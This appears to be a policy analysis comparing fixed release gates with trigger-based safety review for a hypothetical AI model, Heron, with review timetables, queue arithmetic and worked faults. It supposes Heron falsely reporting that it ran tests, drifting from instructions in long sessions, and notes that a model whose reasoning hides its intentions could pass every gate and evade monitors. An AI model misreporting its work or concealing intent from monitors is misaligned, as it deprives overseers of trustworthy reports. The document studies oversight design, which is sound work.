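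| Before the large training run | Can the developer contain and stop a model whose abilities it can only forecast? | Attempts to break out of the training systems, a shutdown test and a written forecast | A safety executive with no product targets | 14 days | The run does not start until the developer fixes the systems or plans a smaller run |
| Before staff use | Is Heron safe enough for 100 employees under monitoring? | 3,000 varied tests without a serious failure, and a measure of how much planted misconduct the monitor misses | The same executive, after reading another team's dissent | 7 days | Heron stays in isolated systems |
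| Before limited outside access | Did staff use reveal new failures, and do the safeguards prevent misuse? | Records of all eight weeks, and attacks on the safeguards by outside testers | The board's safety committee and an outside reviewer, who must both agree | 30 days | No outsider gets access, and staff use continues only if it is safe |
| Before general release | Do the partners' results support use by millions of people? | Failures and attempted misuse during the partner month | The same committee and reviewer | 14 days | Partners keep limited access for up to 60 days |

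If the deciders miss a deadline, Heron stays at its current stage. Otherwise the developer could win approval by sending more documents than anyone could read in time. The deciders must also explain in writing what evidence they still need, so that they cannot block Heron by staying silent. The four reviews take 65 days in total if none overlaps with other work.

Compared with OpenAI's November policy, Heron's gates add a review before training and separate release to partners from release to the public. The gates end at general release, so later updates do not need approval.

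### A safety case that stays open

Under repeated review, Heron has no scheduled stops. The developer writes a safety case before training begins and keeps it up to date. The case lists the evidence for each claim and the conditions that would undermine it. Work continues until one of four triggers reopens a claim.

| Trigger | Rule for Heron | What happens during the review |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | A score for a dangerous ability is 10 percent higher than at the last full review | Training pauses at the next saved copy |
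| New tool or permission | The developer wants to connect Heron to something it could not reach before | The new connection stays off |
| Incident | Staff confirm that Heron went beyond its instructions or that a safeguard failed | The affected kind of use stops |
| Set interval | 60 days have passed since the last review | Approval lapses on day 60 unless new test results support it |

OpenAI has already acted on events like two of these. It classified Astra as Critical after further tests and, eWeek reported, put its largest planned training run on hold after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's governance framework uses monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents as evidence about risk. Heron's rules go further and specify in advance which events reopen the safety case and what has to stop.

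The capability rule compares Heron with the version that reviewers last examined in full. If it compared each version only with the one before, ten successive 2 percent gains in a score would compound to about 22 percent without triggering a review.

A new tool can cause problems even when it and the model have each passed their own tests. GAO describes a similar case at Microsoft, which tested the parts of its Surface Duo separately but found a hinge problem only when it dropped the assembled device.

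### Three faults

Suppose a wrong setting lets one of the training computers reach the internet. At the first gate, testers trying to break out of the system find the connection before Heron exists, and engineers close it. Under repeated review, none of the four triggers applies at the start of training. If a reviewer first checks the network on day ten, Heron has already trained for ten days with access to the internet. If nobody checks, engineers may not learn of the connection until there is an incident.

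But the gate also delays runs with no such fault. If one run in 20 had a bad setting, the developer would spend 280 days in review for each bad setting it caught. Much of this time could overlap with other preparation, since engineers can test the network while colleagues assemble the training data. Bringing in testers while the systems are being designed would be better still. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends something similar for weapons, because tests late in development often reveal problems that come from optimistic plans made much earlier.

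The second fault appears only in sessions that last many hours, when Heron gradually stops following an instruction to keep its results inside the company. The 3,000 tests run before staff use Heron are too short to reveal this. OpenAI's tests of its long-running model had the same limitation. Employees run 100 long sessions a day, and Heron breaks the instruction in one of every 500, or about once every five days.

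Over eight weeks, that comes to about 11 failures. Reviewers at the third gate should find the problem in the records, but the gate rules don't require anyone to act before then. Under repeated review, the first failure that the monitor catches counts as an incident. If the monitor catches 60 percent of failures, it catches the first one after about eight days on average, when Heron has failed about twice. The developer can then stop long sessions while short ones continue.

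That advantage depends on what share of failures the monitor catches. If it caught only 5 percent, it would more likely than not miss all 11, in which case the incident trigger would never apply. At the gate before staff use, somebody measures that share with planted misconduct. Without such a test, the developer could mistake a lack of alerts for good behaviour.

The third fault comes from an update after general release. The developer retrains Heron to finish more coding tasks, and the new version sometimes reports that it has run a test when it hasn't. Heron has already passed the last fixed gate, so nobody has to review the update. The update doesn't set off the first two triggers either, because Heron's scores for dangerous abilities have not risen and it has no new tools. Unless a customer notices and complains, the false reports continue until the next scheduled review.

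With reviews every 60 days, an update made at a random time waits an average of 30 days for review. If customers give Heron a million coding tasks a day and Heron makes a false report on one in 10,000, they receive about 3,000 false reports in that time. With reviews every six months, as at the companies GAO studied, they would receive about 9,000. The developer could do better by making every retraining a fifth trigger and running a short set of behaviour tests before the new version replaces the old one.

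| Fault | Four fixed gates | Repeated review with four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection in the training system | Found before training | Found during training, perhaps after an incident |
| Broken instruction in long sessions | Found after eight weeks and about 11 failures | Found after about eight days and two failures, if the monitor works well |
| False reports after an update | No review required | Found after a complaint or at the next scheduled review |

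I chose these faults to show where the designs differ, so the table can't show which design would catch more faults in practice.

### How many reviews would be open at once

Suppose that a company releases four models in seven weeks. The average number of open reviews is the number of models arriving each day multiplied by the number of days each review takes. Four models in 49 days, with 30 days of review each, would keep about 2.4 reviews open at once:

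(4 / 49) × 30 ≈ 2.4

A team that could handle only two reviews at a time would finish one every 15 days, while a new model arrived about every 12. After a year, about five models would be waiting, and a new arrival would wait nearly three months for its review to begin. A team that could handle three at a time would keep up on average, though several models arriving in the same week could still cause delays. If every model went through Heron's full 65 days of gates, about 5.3 reviews would be open at once on average.

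These figures apply only if every model is equally new. If three of the four were close variants and needed only ten days each, the average would fall from 2.4 to about 1.2. The reviewers would then need a rule for what counts as a close variant, because a developer in a hurry would want to call most of its models variants.

Repeated review replaces a few long reviews with many shorter ones. If a company had four models in service and each triggered two reviews a month, reviewers would start eight reviews a month. If each took three days, fewer than one would be open on average, but if each took 30 days, eight would be. Repeated review is therefore practical only if most reviews reopen one or two claims instead of the whole safety case.

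Reviewers can also lose capacity while new work keeps arriving. GAO found in 2026 that staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office had limited the depth and breadth of its oversight. It also found that stopping work on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. A company that released four models every seven weeks would release about five during a disruption of that length.

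### Delay and capture

Repeated review usually delays a sound model less than fixed gates do. The fixed gates could delay Heron by up to 65 days even if it had no faults, while repeated review would delay it only when a trigger applied, and often only part of its use would stop. But the developer can't predict when these interruptions will come. A partner that has built a product on Heron may prefer a known wait before launch to a sudden suspension afterwards.

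Each design is open to capture in a different way. A fixed gate concentrates pressure on one decision, often just before a launch, when a refusal hurts the company most. But outsiders can at least ask whether a decision was made and who made it. Under repeated review, the same reviewers may make dozens of small decisions with the developer's engineers, none of which seems important enough to dispute. A heavy workload also gives reviewers a reason to classify a serious change as minor.

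The developer also controls much of the information that triggers a review. If it describes an incident as an ordinary software bug, no one reopens the safety case, and there is no missing approval for an outsider to notice. An auditor could check for this by randomly sampling updates, new permissions and monitor alerts, and asking whether each should have triggered a review. Both designs would still need the remedies for capture, such as published dissent.

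### Combining the two

A combined design would keep Heron's four gates and use one safety case for all of them. Between gates, any of the five triggers, including retraining, would reopen the claims it affected. This design would suit OpenAI's proposal for reviews partway through a training run, because reviewers could use the same case then as at the start.

The developer would still have to stop before training, before staff use and before each outside release. Reviewers would read the records of staff use as they arrived, so the third gate might take ten days after the trial instead of 30. If the last gate also took seven days instead of 14, Heron's total wait would fall from 65 days to 38. Reviewers would do about as much work as before, but more of it while Heron was already in limited use.

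Approval at each gate would cover a stated number of users, set of tools and period of time. If the safeguards for one tool were not ready, the developer could hold that tool back and submit the rest. A developer planning to publish Heron's weights should keep the full last gate, because any review triggered after publication would come too late.

The reviewers who handle the triggers would need to know the developer's systems well, which takes time inside the company. Different people should make the decisions at the gates. They would know less about the company's daily work, but they would not be judging a model they had already helped keep in use.

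*Leading Practices* (Derritt, 2026) describes how companies increase their investment as the case for a product matures, regardless of how much time has passed or what the team has promised. Heron's developer could support this design with a similar rule, releasing computing power for the next part of training only after results from the last part supported the safety case. That would give the training team a reason to produce the evidence quickly.

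Companies might adopt only the convenient half of the combination, for example by citing GAO's advice to replace gates with triggers but omitting its requirement for mature technology. Weapons programs have been similarly selective. In 2025 GAO found that most programs used modular designs, which the law generally requires, but few planned a minimum viable product or the digital tools meant to accompany it. GAO considers these practices most effective together. A rule for AI would therefore need to require both the gates and the triggers.

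Even the full combination would miss some faults. If the tests and the monitor both relied on Heron's written reasoning, a version whose reasoning did not reveal its intentions could pass every gate and never cause an alert. An incident trigger also works only after a first incident, which may be the disaster the review was meant to prevent. And a customer could connect Heron to a factory's control system without telling the developer. That new and possibly dangerous permission should reopen the safety case, but the developer would have no record of it.
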